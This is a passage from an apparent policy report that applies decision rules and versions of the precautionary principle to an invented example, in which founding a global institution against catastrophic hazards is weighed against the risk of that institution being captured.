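| New institution | 90 | 30 | 85 | 30 |

Reform requires little sacrifice, but if the hazard is real, civilization is badly damaged and slowly recovers part of what it lost. A sound new institution requires giving up more money and freedom but contains the hazard almost completely. A captured one also contains the hazard, because its rulers want to survive, but it governs oppressively for a long time. Capture doesn't affect the first two rows, because nobody founds the institution in those cases.

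All these numbers are invented. For the rules that use probabilities, the scores should also reflect how much better one outcome is than another, so that the step from 0 to 50 is worth as much as the step from 50 to 100.

### Maximin

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is 0 for carrying on, 20 for reform and 30 for the new institution, so the new institution is the maximin choice. The rule needs no probabilities, which is its main attraction when nobody has good ones.

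The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only for special circumstances. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) lists his three conditions: people cannot assign reliable probabilities, they care very little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and the rejected options have outcomes they could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives the example of choosing between option A, with either $100 or a bullet, and option B, with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should probably take B. Gardiner adds that the worst case must be realistic.

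In the invented example, Rawls's conditions support choosing reform over carrying on more strongly than they support choosing the new institution over reform. If there is no hazard, reform scores 2 points lower than carrying on, but it raises the worst score from 0 to 20. The new institution raises the worst score by only another 10. If there is no hazard, it scores 8 points lower than reform when it is sound and 68 points lower when it is captured, and most people would care about losing 68 points.

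Economists have long objected that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. It would choose a certain bad outcome over a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth if the other option also carried a tiny chance of something worse. Sunstein replies that this example includes probabilities, while the case for maximin assumes there are none. Milton Friedman denied that people ever face choices without probabilities, since we can treat them as if they assigned one to every conceivable event. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that dogs can still face real uncertainty. He quotes the political theorist Jon Elster, who said that a political scientist could be induced to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would act on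 the number.

Sunstein gives more weight to the objection that complete ignorance of probabilities is rare. Regulators can often say that a risk lies between, for example, 1 and 5 percent, and maximin makes no use of that information. Maximin could also lead a society facing ten potential catastrophes of unknown probability to spend so much on removing the first that it had nothing left for an extremely bad hazard with a 90 percent chance of occurring.

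He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not cause very large losses. When the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable even if some prove unnecessary. His approach is a rough cost–benefit test without probabilities. It seems more sensible than plain maximin, but it does not clearly favour the new institution here.

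### Minimax regret

Minimax regret accounts for both failing to act against a real hazard and acting against one that did not exist. An option's regret in each state is the best score available in that state minus the option's own score. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The best scores in the four states are 100, 100, 85 and 30.

| Option | No hazard, sound | No hazard, captured | Hazard, sound | Hazard, captured | Largest regret |
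|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 0 | 85 | 30 | 85 |
| Reform existing bodies | 2 | 2 | 65 | 10 | 65 |
| New institution | 10 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The rule favors reform by only 5 points. Like maximin, it needs no probabilities, but it also takes into account the losses from a needless precaution.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, objects that the rule ignores every regret except the largest. Another well-known problem is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the rule's recommendation. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that scores 95 if there is a hazard and the institution would have been sound, and 10 in every other state. Its largest regret is 90, so the rule rejects it. But adding it raises the best score in the third state from 85 to 95, which raises reform's largest regret to 75. The new institution's largest regret stays at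 70, so the rule now recommends the new institution.

Nehring offers a possible defence, arguing that people should look for a robust choice when probabilities are unclear. Because robustness depends on the context, he argues, such a choice can legitimately break the usual consistency conditions. That may be right in principle, but it lets anyone who controls the list of options steer the result, so users of this rule should settle the list first and leave out any option that nobody would seriously adopt.

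### Expected value

Expected value uses every score in a row, and therefore needs probabilities. Let *b* be the probability of the hazard, and suppose that capture has a 20 percent chance whether or not there is a hazard. Then:

- Carrying on is worth 100(1 − *b*) + 0*b* = 100 − 100*b*.
- Reform is worth 98(1 − *b*) + 20*b* = 98 − 78*b*.
- The new institution is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 without the hazard and 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 30 = 74 with it, or 78 − 4*b* overall.

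Carrying on and reform have the same expected value when 2 = 22*b*, or when *b* is about 9 percent. Reform and the new institution have the same expected value when 20 = 74*b*, or when *b* is about 27 percent. Carrying on therefore has the highest expected value when *b* is below about 9 percent, reform when *b* is between about 9 and 27 percent, and the new institution when *b* is higher.

The second threshold holds only if capture is no more likely when the hazard is real. But frightened governments might hand over power with fewer checks, which would make capture more likely. If the chance of capture is 40 percent when there is a hazard and 20 percent otherwise, the threshold rises to about 32 percent.

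The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes maximizing expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. Expected utility is expected value with outcomes scored, as they are here, by how much the decision-maker cares about them. The theory is appealing partly because it weighs both how likely and how serious each outcome is. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, gives the example of a doctor who can treat moderate acne with either a drug that relieves it or one that has a 90 percent chance of curing it and a 10 percent chance of killing the patient. The second drug will probably bring about the best outcome, but the doctor should still prescribe the first. Similarly, someone who thinks a hazard is unlikely should not carry on as usual just because that would probably turn out best.

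The rule is harder to defend when the probabilities are little more than guesses. One old suggestion is to treat all the states as equally likely if there is no reason to think otherwise. With four states, this gives 50 for carrying on, 59 for reform and 58.75 for the new institution. But splitting the hazard into a pandemic and a war makes six states and raises the hazard's share of the probability from a half to two-thirds. The new institution then beats reform by about 58 to 46, without any new evidence. Sunstein calls the suggestion essentially arbitrary, and this example supports him.

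### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The opposite worry about expected value is that a very bad outcome can dominate the calculation however unlikely it is. Suppose someone thinking of all future generations replaces the two zeros in the first row with minus one million. Reform then beats carrying on once the hazard's probability reaches one in 500,000, and the other scores hardly affect the result.

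The economists Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus disagreed about a real case of this. In 2009, Weitzman warned of a small chance of ten or even twenty degrees of global warming, and suggested that such a disaster could dominate a cost–benefit analysis despite its low probability. Nordhaus replied that the disaster would require several improbable things at once: an unusually sensitive climate, unusually severe damage, and governments that were unusually complacent as the danger signs appeared. He feared that Weitzman's reasoning would leave us overwhelmed by anxiety.

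Rendall compares the dispute to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of infinite bliss justifies trying to believe in God. Burning more fossil fuel might destroy civilization, but cutting emissions could conceivably do so too, by causing a depression, militarist governments and then nuclear war. If that loss were literally infinite, both policies would have an infinite expected loss and the rule could not rank them. Rendall replies that extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, so probabilities still matter. Climate scientists have a well-supported account of how emissions cause damage, and there is no comparable account of how cutting them would start a nuclear war.

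The same reply applies to an untested institution. Someone who scores extinction at minus one million should be willing to consider a similar score for a permanent tyranny. Both sides can then cite a vast loss, so the size of the stakes cannot decide between them. They have to compare probabilities, and each side should have a plausible account of how the disaster it fears would come about.

Another way to stop tiny probabilities from dominating is to hold that value has an upper limit. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) explains that with such a limit, no prize is large enough to justify a large sacrifice for a sufficiently small chance of it. The invented scale has such a limit, so an event with a probability of one in a million can change an expected score by at most 0.0001 points. But the paper also describes serious problems with this view. What we should do today might depend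 on how well ancient societies or distant aliens fared. A lower limit is also much less plausible than an upper one, because a world of torment seems many times worse if it contains ten times as many victims. An upper limit therefore restricts how much value extinction can destroy by ending a good future, but not how bad a cruel and permanent regime could be.

### Scoring capture as low as extinction

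The table gives a captured institution 30 points because its rule is oppressive but could end. If nobody could ever remove it, capture would itself be an irreversible catastrophe, and 0 would be a more natural score. The last row would then become 90, 0, 85, 0.

Maximin now recommends reform, because reform's worst case is 20 and the other two options' worst cases are 0. Minimax regret still recommends reform, and the new institution's largest regret grows from 70 to 100. The new institution's expected value is now 72 − 4*b*, which equals reform's when 26 = 74*b*, so the threshold for choosing it rises from about 27 to about 35 percent.

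The third premise of the argument for boldness is that the institution adds less risk than it removes. This premise is easier to satisfy than the expected-value threshold. In this version of the table, a sound institution prevents the catastrophe completely, so the premise holds whenever *b* is above the 20 percent chance of capture. The expected-value threshold is higher because the calculation also includes the institution's ordinary costs and the possibility of reform.

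A tyranny that caused mass suffering could be worse than extinction. If capture scores −50, the threshold rises again to about 49 percent. People who agree on how likely capture is may therefore still disagree about founding an institution because they differ on how bad capture would be.

### Using a range of probabilities

Decision-makers may be able to estimate some probabilities and not others. The survey *Decision Theory* calls this ambiguity. Daniel Ellsberg devised an experiment that shows how people respond to it. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) reports that people do not mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single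 probability fits these preferences. Preferring the first urn for black implies that black has a chance below one half in the second, and preferring it for red implies the same about red, but the two chances must add up to one.

Gilboa and Schmeidler propose that such people consider a set of probabilities, work out the expected utility of each option under every member of the set, and choose the option whose lowest result is highest. If the share of black balls could be anything from 30 to 70 percent, a bet on the second urn is worth $30 at worst, against $50 for the first. This rule is called maxmin expected utility. It is the same as expected utility if the set contains only one probability, and the same as maximin if it contains every probability.

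In the invented example, suppose experts put the probability of the hazard between 5 and 40 percent and the probability of capture between 10 and 30 percent. All three options do worst when the hazard is most likely, and the new institution does worst when capture is most likely too. The lowest expected scores are 60 for carrying on, 66.8 for reform and 70.6 for the new institution, so the new institution wins. If the upper limit for capture were 50 percent instead of 30, the new institution's lowest score would be 59 and reform would win. Reform wins once that limit exceeds about 37 percent, so the experts can concentrate on whether capture could be more likely than that.

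The main technical objection concerns information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue that people who follow rules of this kind may take irrelevant sunk costs into account or refuse free information. Suppose you will win $100 if a fair coin lands heads, so the bet is worth $50. A friend has seen the coin and a ball drawn from the second urn, and offers to tell you whether they "match", meaning heads with black or tails with red. If they match, you win only if the ball was black, and if they don't, you win only if it was red. If the share of black balls could be anything, either answer lowers the worst-case value of your bet from $50 to nothing, so under such a rule you would rather not hear it.

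Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that such behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In the coin example, someone who expects the answer to make them abandon a bet they now think is good has a reason not to hear it. This makes the behaviour understandable, but a public body that refused to hear evidence about capture would be hard to defend.

A more practical objection is that a rule based on the worst probability in the set is too cautious. The people who proposed the rule partly accept this. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) defines a choice as objectively rational if the decision-maker can convince others that it is right. In the model, this means that the choice does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set. When no option passes that test,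 people still have to choose, and a choice is subjectively rational if others cannot convince them that it is wrong. Maxmin expected utility is one way to rank the options that the first test leaves unranked, but it rests on a demanding assumption, called Caution, that anyone without a compelling reason to prefer an uncertain option should take a certain one. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues say that people who find this too extreme could use a smaller set of probabilities.

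### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Expected value treats a 5 percent chance of disaster as exactly five times as important as a 1 percent chance. Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ about this. On her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, they may care more about what happens in the worse cases, even if they agree about all the probabilities and scores.

Risk-weighted expected utility is the worst score plus each successive improvement, multiplied by a weight *r*(*p*) that depends on the probability *p* of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², improvements that aren't certain count for less than they do in ordinary expected utility, and the proportional reduction is larger for less likely ones.

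Suppose that the hazard has a probability of 25 percent, capture has a probability of 20 percent, and capture is again worth 30 points. The rule multiplies each gain above the worst outcome by the square of the probability of getting it. The new institution guarantees 30 points. It has an 80 percent chance of reaching at least 85, which adds 55 × 0.8² = 35.2, and a 60 percent chance of reaching 90, which adds 5 × 0.6² = 1.8, for a total of 67. Reform gets 20 + 78 × 0.75² = 63.9, and carrying on gets 100 × 0.75² = 56.3. The new institution therefore ranks first, although reform has the higher ordinary expected value, 78.5 against 77. The extra weight on bad outcomes lowers the hazard probability above which the new institution beats reform from 27 to about 22 percent.

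But risk aversion does not always favour the institution. If capture scores 0 and has a 40 percent chance, the institution is itself the option with a large chance of disaster. The expected-value threshold is then about 59 percent, and the same weighting raises it to about 63 percent.

In Buchak's example, a policy of unlimited emissions gives future people a 5 percent chance of −10,000 and a 95 percent chance of 500. Cutting emissions gives them a 1 percent chance of −10,000 and a 99 percent chance of 0. Unlimited emissions has the higher expected value, at −25 compared with −100. If people give the worst 5 percent of outcomes about 12 percent of the weight, cutting emissions scores much higher.

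Buchak argues that when we decide on behalf of someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a driver who discovers broken seatbelts needs the passengers' permission to set off without fixing them, but doesn't need permission to fix them and arrive late. She speculates that it is reasonable to care about the worse half of the outcomes up to about five times as much as the better half. Maximin is more cautious than is reasonable, because it gives no weight to good outcomes.

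Her opponents can ask why people may complain that a decision was too risky but not that it was too timid. She admits that she does not know what explains the difference, and appeals to ordinary practice. Extinction may pose a further difficulty, because her argument concerns future people who bear a risk without agreeing to it. There would be many such people under a captured institution but none after extinction, so her principle may support caution about the institution more directly than caution about extinction.

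The standard objection to any such weighting is that people who use it may make a plan and later want to abandon it. Buchak holds that we should judge whole courses of action instead of isolated choices. She also notes that attitudes to risk matter much less when a gamble is repeated many times, since the results average out. Nobody can repeat a gamble on extinction, so attitudes to risk matter a great deal here.

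### Maxipok

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *A safe governance space for humanity* (Fisher and Sandberg, 2022) reports his explanation of how it differs from maximin. If every option leaves some chance of extinction, all the worst cases are equally bad, and maximin gives no reason to make extinction less likely. It might even suggest that we all start "partying as if there were no tomorrow". Maxipok still favours the option that makes existential catastrophe least likely.

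What maxipok recommends in the invented example depends on which outcomes count as OK. If anything above 0 counts, reform and the new institution both guarantee an OK outcome, so they tie. If capture scores 0, only reform does, so it wins. If 20 and 30 both represent a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential, carrying on and reform have the same probability of success, 1 − *b*. The new institution has an 80 percent chance of success, so it wins once *b* exceeds 20 percent.

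The best-known objection is that some outcomes can be OK and still much worse than others. Forethought imagines a strong world government that would reduce this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero, but would also make civilization 5 percent less valuable at all future times, by reducing diversity and locking in more authoritarian control. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, with *P*₀ and *K*₀ the values if nothing is done. The change in expected value is:

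(*P* − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*(*K* − *K*₀)

With *K*₀ at 100, the government gains 0.01 × 100 = 1 point from greater safety and loses 5 from the poorer future. Maxipok still recommends the government because it counts only the gain from safety.

Defenders of maxipok can reply that possible futures are either nearly worthless or extremely good, with little in between. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible one over time. Forethought doubts this, because a permanent dictator might never learn what is good, or might not care, and different groups could divide up the future's resources and use them very differently. These doubts are a serious problem for using maxipok to judge an untested institution, because one of critics' main fears is that the institution would cause a moderate but permanent loss of freedom.

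A more modest defence of maxipok is that Bostrom never meant it to be exact. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* quotes his remark that it is "at best" a rule of thumb, and argues that a heuristic cannot be true or false. But people can still apply a heuristic where it does not work. Maxipok is useful for comparing options that differ mainly in how likely they are to prevent extinction, but much less useful when one of them would also change how everyone lives afterwards.

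### Choosing a rule, and what to do when rules disagree

The table below compares the rules. Expected value and risk-weighted utility use a probability of 25 percent for the hazard and 20 percent for capture. Maxmin expected utility uses ranges of 5 to 40 percent for the hazard and 10 to 30 percent for capture. Under maxipok, any outcome above 0 counts as OK.

| Rule | Capture scores 30 | Capture scores 0 |
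|---|---|---|
| Maximin | New institution | Reform |
| Minimax regret | Reform | Reform |
| Expected value | Reform | Reform |
| Maxmin expected utility | New institution | Reform |
| Risk-weighted utility | New institution | Reform |
| Maxipok | Tie between reform and new institution | Reform |

If the probabilities are well founded, expected value is the natural starting point. For a one-time decision that exposes others to disaster, there is a good case for giving worse outcomes some extra weight. Anyone who does this should state the weight and apply it to the capture of the institution as well as to the hazard.

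More often, only ranges will be available. An analyst can first check whether one option is best throughout them, as Sunstein's breakeven analysis does for regulation. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator can adopt it without knowing more. In the example with capture at 30 points, if the hazard is between 10 and 25 percent and capture is at least 20 percent likely, reform has the highest expected value for every combination. If no option is best throughout, maxmin expected utility is a reasonable cautious choice, as long as the range contains only probabilities that somebody can defend. If the range includes every possible probability, the rule gives the same recommendation as maximin.

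If we don't have even rough probabilities, maximin is reasonable when Sunstein's conditions hold, and minimax regret is reasonable when both kinds of mistake would be serious and the list of options is settled. Both rules depend on the table including the true worst cases. If the institution could fail in ways that nobody has listed, its worst score may be lower than 30, and maximin's recommendation becomes unreliable.

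When the rules disagree, finding the number that causes the disagreement is more useful than counting how many rules favour each option, since several of them share the same focus on bad outcomes. In the table above, the rules disagree when capture scores 30 and agree when it scores 0. At these probabilities, people who think capture would be permanent therefore have little to gain from arguing about rules and would do better to argue about whether it really would be permanent. Choosing a rule before seeing its recommendation also helps, because people will otherwise be tempted to pick whichever rule supports the option they already preferred.

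Reform may look attractive here only because of the score I gave it. If it were worth 5 points in a hazard instead of 20, minimax regret would pick the new institution. At that score, with capture worth 30 points and 20 percent likely, reform would also never have the highest expected value. Carrying on would be best if the chance of a hazard were below about 23 percent, and the new institution would be best above that. Anyone who recommends reform as a safe compromise should therefore show that the reformed bodies could do something useful in an emergency.

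## Check whether a precautionary principle favours either side

People who cannot agree on probabilities or scores often appeal to a precautionary principle. Depending on the version, uncertainty about a serious harm is either no excuse for inaction or itself a reason to act. Supporters and opponents of a new institution can both appeal to the popular version, "better safe than sorry".

### Three forms of the principle

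In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed to the weak form of the precautionary principle: where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The declaration does not specify how much they should do, and they must still consider costs because it covers only cost-effective measures.

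Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is a reason to act. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) says this form requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. The risk has to be scientifically plausible, but the threshold for plausibility is low.

Another form shifts the burden of proof to whoever proposes an activity. The best-known example is the Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proponent usually has to prove that the activity is safe only up to some threshold, though critics sometimes take the requirement to be absolute certainty. Much then depends on where the threshold lies and what counts as a new activity.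 A world authority is clearly new, but so are the weapons and pathogens that laboratories will develop under business as usual, so this form does not automatically protect the present arrangement.

### The strong form forbids both options

The strong form of the precautionary principle requires governments to take stringent measures rather than continue business as usual, because nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could plausibly cause an irreversible catastrophe and nobody can rule that out. But it also forbids them to create a world authority, because officials could plausibly use its powers to make themselves permanent rulers, and nobody can rule that out either. It forbids reform too, because a reformed body might be too weak to prevent the catastrophe.

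Sunstein argues that the principle is paralysing because it forbids every course of action, including inaction. He gives the example of arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the old limit of 50 parts per billion might have led to over 100 deaths a year. A limit of 10 parts per billion would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. But spending also carries a risk, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. On one low-end estimate, every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, so the stricter limit could cause up to 30 deaths. Higher water bills might also drive people to private wells, which contain more arsenic. Sunstein does not endorse any of these estimates, but his argument does not depend on them, because under the strong form of the principle a plausible risk is enough to rule out an option.

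He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and overlook others. They do this partly because of loss aversion and partly because they fear unfamiliar risks more than familiar ones that are statistically larger. Both tendencies would make creating a new institution look reckless and keeping the existing nuclear arsenals look cautious.

Even experts on precaution disagree about which option is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would do some harm to land animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake scores −12 and the harm to animals −5, the worst result is −17 with treatment, because the lake might die anyway, and −12 without it. Hansson concludes that precaution means leaving the lake alone. Under the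 minimax regret rule, treatment is the better choice, since its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. An institution that might fail to stop a catastrophe and also oppress people poses the same problem.

Defenders of the principle reply that Sunstein misrepresents it. The economist Alan Randall says Sunstein assumes that every risk, however small, triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most versions mention only severe dangers, and in many historical cases failing to regulate did much more harm than regulating. This is a reasonable answer about arsenic, but it helps less here, because extinction and permanent tyranny are both severe enough to trigger any version. One may well be much more likely than the other, but in that case we can choose by comparing their probabilities, without the principle.

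### Gardiner's conditions

Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) is the most careful attempt to limit the principle. He takes Rawls's conditions for using maximin and adds that the outcomes must be realistic. Buying insurance fits these conditions well, since the premium is small and losing an uninsured house is unacceptable. The table below applies the conditions to each side of the choice, using the payoffs from the invented example with capture at 30 points.

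| Condition | Founding the institution to avoid the hazard | Carrying on to avoid capture |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities are unknown or very unreliable | Usually holds | Usually holds |
| People care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum | Doubtful, because the minimum is long oppression (30) | Fails, because the minimum is extinction (0) |
| The rejected option has unacceptable outcomes | Holds | Holds if capture is permanent, and is arguable otherwise |
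| The outcomes are realistic | Depends on the hazard | Depends on the institution |

The conditions give a clear answer when only one danger is realistic. If capture is unrealistic, the institution guarantees at least 85 points, people give up at most 15 by choosing it, and carrying on could end in extinction, so every condition supports the institution. If the hazard is unrealistic, carrying on guarantees 100 points and every condition supports carrying on. When both dangers are realistic, no option guarantees a minimum that most people would accept, including reform, whose minimum is 20. Gardiner's version is therefore consistent, but it doesn't settle the hardest cases. It is mainly useful for focusing the argument on which dangers are realistic.

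*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's principle does not capture our intuitions even about the standard environmental cases. It argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation do better, and that ranking precautionary principles from weak to strong makes little sense. If so, people designing an institution may learn more from specific precautions than from a general principle.

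### Restricting the principle to catastrophes

Sunstein himself never opposed all precaution. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2005) he proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, and suggested that regulators might then do best to eliminate the worst of the worst-case scenarios. A year later, Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gave three reasons for taking special precautions against such scenarios:

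- People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.
- Politicians may delay without good reason when precautions cost money now and the benefits arrive in the distant future.
- Risk with known probabilities differs from uncertainty.

These reasons support guarding against capture of the new institution as well as against the delay that worries its supporters. Strict limits on the institution's powers make it slower and less effective from its first day, while the benefit may come decades later, when somebody tries to abuse those powers. Its founders would therefore have the same motive to put off the limits. Sunstein's version supports protection against both catastrophes but does not rank them.

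The philosopher Daniel Steel addresses the contradiction by requiring a precautionary principle to specify a harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution, and not to recommend against its own precaution. Users first choose the harm they want to avoid, then adopt the least demanding standard of evidence that produces no contradiction. Here the harm is an irreversible catastrophe. If the standard is just a plausible story, the principle forbids both options, so users have to raise the standard. They might next require evidence from similar cases. Rulers have often taken over national institutions, and the world has come close to nuclear war. But nobody has seen a permanent world tyranny or a war from which humanity could not recover, so similar cases don't clearly show that either danger would be irreversible. There may be a standard that admits one danger and excludes the other, but anyone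 who proposes it should give a reason for it other than that it suits their side.

Another suggestion, from the philosopher Martin Peterson, is to remove any option that has any chance of an outcome below some fixed level, then choose among the rest by other means. If the level is 10 points and capture scores 30, this removes only carrying on. If capture scores 0, it also removes the new institution, leaving reform. In a real choice, unlike in the invented table, every option has some chance of ending in extinction, so the rule would remove them all.

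### Is a global institution a risk of systemic ruin?

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) offer a different defence in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They limit the principle to risks of total ruin, meaning harms that could spread through a whole system and destroy it. For these, they want anyone who proposes an action to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They answer the charge that the principle leads to paralysis with the example of crossing the road. A pedestrian who makes a mistake may die, but the mistake does not spread to other pedestrians, so the principle does not apply.

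Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable, mainly because small risks add up, as they do over the years under a constant hazard rate. If people take a risk of one in ten thousand 50,000 times, the chance of ruin is over 99 percent. Treating every such risk this way goes too far, because a risk that people take only once stays at one in ten thousand, and if each later risk is half the one before, the total never exceeds two in ten thousand. The argument does apply to state risks, such as living with nuclear arsenals or under a world authority that somebody might capture.

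They also treat ruin as an infinite loss, which no benefit could outweigh. As with Pascal's wager, this gives no reason to prefer one option over another when both could end in ruin.

Their account of which systems are dangerous is more useful. They look for tight connections, no barriers to stop damage from spreading, top-down design, and a short track record. They think the principle applies to genetically modified crops because the plants can spread uncontrollably and farmers grow a single variety over huge areas. They exempt small amounts of nuclear power because the damage from an accident stays local. They trace the nineteenth-century potato famine to the same dependence on a single crop, and they cite an attempt to modernize air traffic control that its managers abandoned after spending $3–6 billion without changing any part of the system.

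A world authority with wide powers has most of these features. When a national government makes a disastrous mistake, other countries can avoid copying it, and some of its citizens can leave. A mistake by a world authority could reach everyone at once, and there would be no other government to compare it with or flee to. By this test, such an institution is a systemic risk. Taleb and colleagues do not discuss world government, but they warn that even an intervention against a real threat of ruin may create new systemic risks. They would rather remove the dangerous activity or put up barriers than add something to the system.

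That advice does not support business as usual, though. A weapon or pathogen that could kill people everywhere is also a systemic risk, and a long period without disaster is poor evidence of safety. The advice favours stopping a dangerous activity over building an authority to manage it. But a ban needs inspectors and penalties, so it usually adds some structure too. A treaty under which each state closes its own laboratories and lets its neighbours check would add much less than Baruch's authority would have. Deudney's separated authorities would provide some of the barriers that a single authority lacks.

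Taleb and colleagues are also too quick to dismiss the danger of doing without an innovation. They call it a deceitful strategy when supporters of modified crops mention famine, and reply that the corn Americans turn into ethanol could feed two-thirds of a billion people. That reply is good only if the simpler remedy of using existing crops for food would work. Critics of a new institution can use the same argument, but they have to show that reforming existing institutions would be enough.

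### Peterson's proof

Some philosophers object that the principle conflicts with the basic requirements of rational choice. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2006) proved two theorems to this effect for people who can say that one outcome is more likely than another but cannot give numerical probabilities. He calls outcomes "fatal" if they are bad enough to trigger the principle and "nonfatal" otherwise.

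The first theorem concerns a version of the principle that says people should be indifferent between two acts if both are equally likely to have a fatal outcome. Suppose two policies each have a 10 percent chance of a fatal outcome. The first has a 9 percent chance of killing a million people and a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and the second has these chances reversed. This version treats the policies as equally good. But Peterson also requires that, other things being equal, a bad outcome should be less likely rather than more likely, which makes the first policy clearly better. A principle that treats all catastrophes alike would be particularly unhelpful for the choice in this report, because it could not distinguish a terrible war from an irreversible catastrophe.

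The second theorem uses a more careful version. If two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and neither outcome is negligibly unlikely, people should prefer the act whose fatal outcome is sufficiently less likely. Peterson showed that this conflicts with three requirements taken together:

- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another in every state of the world, people do not prefer the other.
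- Total order: people can rank all the acts, and if they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they prefer X to Z.
- The Archimedean condition: if a nonfatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better nonfatal one, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome makes up for it exactly.

Most of the difficulty comes from the Archimedean condition, which sometimes allows people to accept a higher chance of catastrophe in return for enough ordinary goods. The precautionary version forbids this whenever the difference in the likelihood of catastrophe is large enough.

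Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the theorem's logic but rejects its premises. He first objects that the theorem assumes a known list of outcomes, while many defenders consider the principle most important when the list is incomplete. An institution with no close precedent is such a case. He also objects that anyone who accepts the principle, as Peterson understands it, already denies that ordinary benefits can make up for a fatal outcome. They would therefore reject the Archimedean condition, so its conflict with the principle is unsurprising.

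His third objection is that Peterson's version ranks acts only by the probability of their most likely fatal outcome. In his example, a repair team can deal with a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. To use invented numbers, suppose the first would kill the team in five different situations, each with a probability of 5 percent, and the second in one situation with a probability of 10 percent. Peterson's version recommends the first, since 5 is less than 10, although it is much more likely to kill the team. The same fault could affect the choice of an institution. Suppose business as usual has a 15 percent chance of ending in extinction, while the new institution has a 10 percent chance of failing to prevent extinction and another 10 percent chance of becoming an equally bad permanent tyranny. Peterson's version would favour the institution, even though its total risk is 20 percent.

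Peterson replied, but his critic maintained his position in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (Boyer-Kassem 2017). According to *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024), Boyer-Kassem apparently conceded that Peterson's way of handling uncertainty, the target of his first objection, can be defended. Stewart also strengthens the theorems by no longer assuming that people can compare every pair of outcomes or likelihoods, and by dropping dominance and total order entirely. The second theorem now needs only one exception, a single pair of options where someone may choose the one with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe. Most people would allow such exceptions. For example, international air travel makes a catastrophic pandemic more likely, but few people think that governments must ban it permanently. *On the Limits of the Precautionary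 Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) likewise proves results showing how hard it is to combine the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

Boyer-Kassem's third objection still seems right about Peterson's wording. A better version would add up all the fatal outcomes, but the conflict over trade-offs would remain. People who want a precautionary decision rule must either refuse all such trade-offs or say how much safety is worth. Peterson allows that the principle might still guide what people believe or how they reach decisions.

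Stewart suggests applying the two kinds of reasoning in turn. People first keep every option that has the highest expected utility under at least one probability they consider reasonable, then use maxmin expected utility to choose among those. In the invented example, the ranges of probability used before are wide enough that all three options pass the first step, so people again choose the new institution in the second.

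### The price of precaution

The philosopher Christian Munthe calls what people give up for safety the "price of precaution". It includes money, lost or delayed benefits, and any new risks that the precaution creates. He asks how high this price may go when the threat is existential. If no loss compares with extinction, then no amount of spending or surveillance seems too much, and each new threat that somebody imagines could justify giving up whatever is left.

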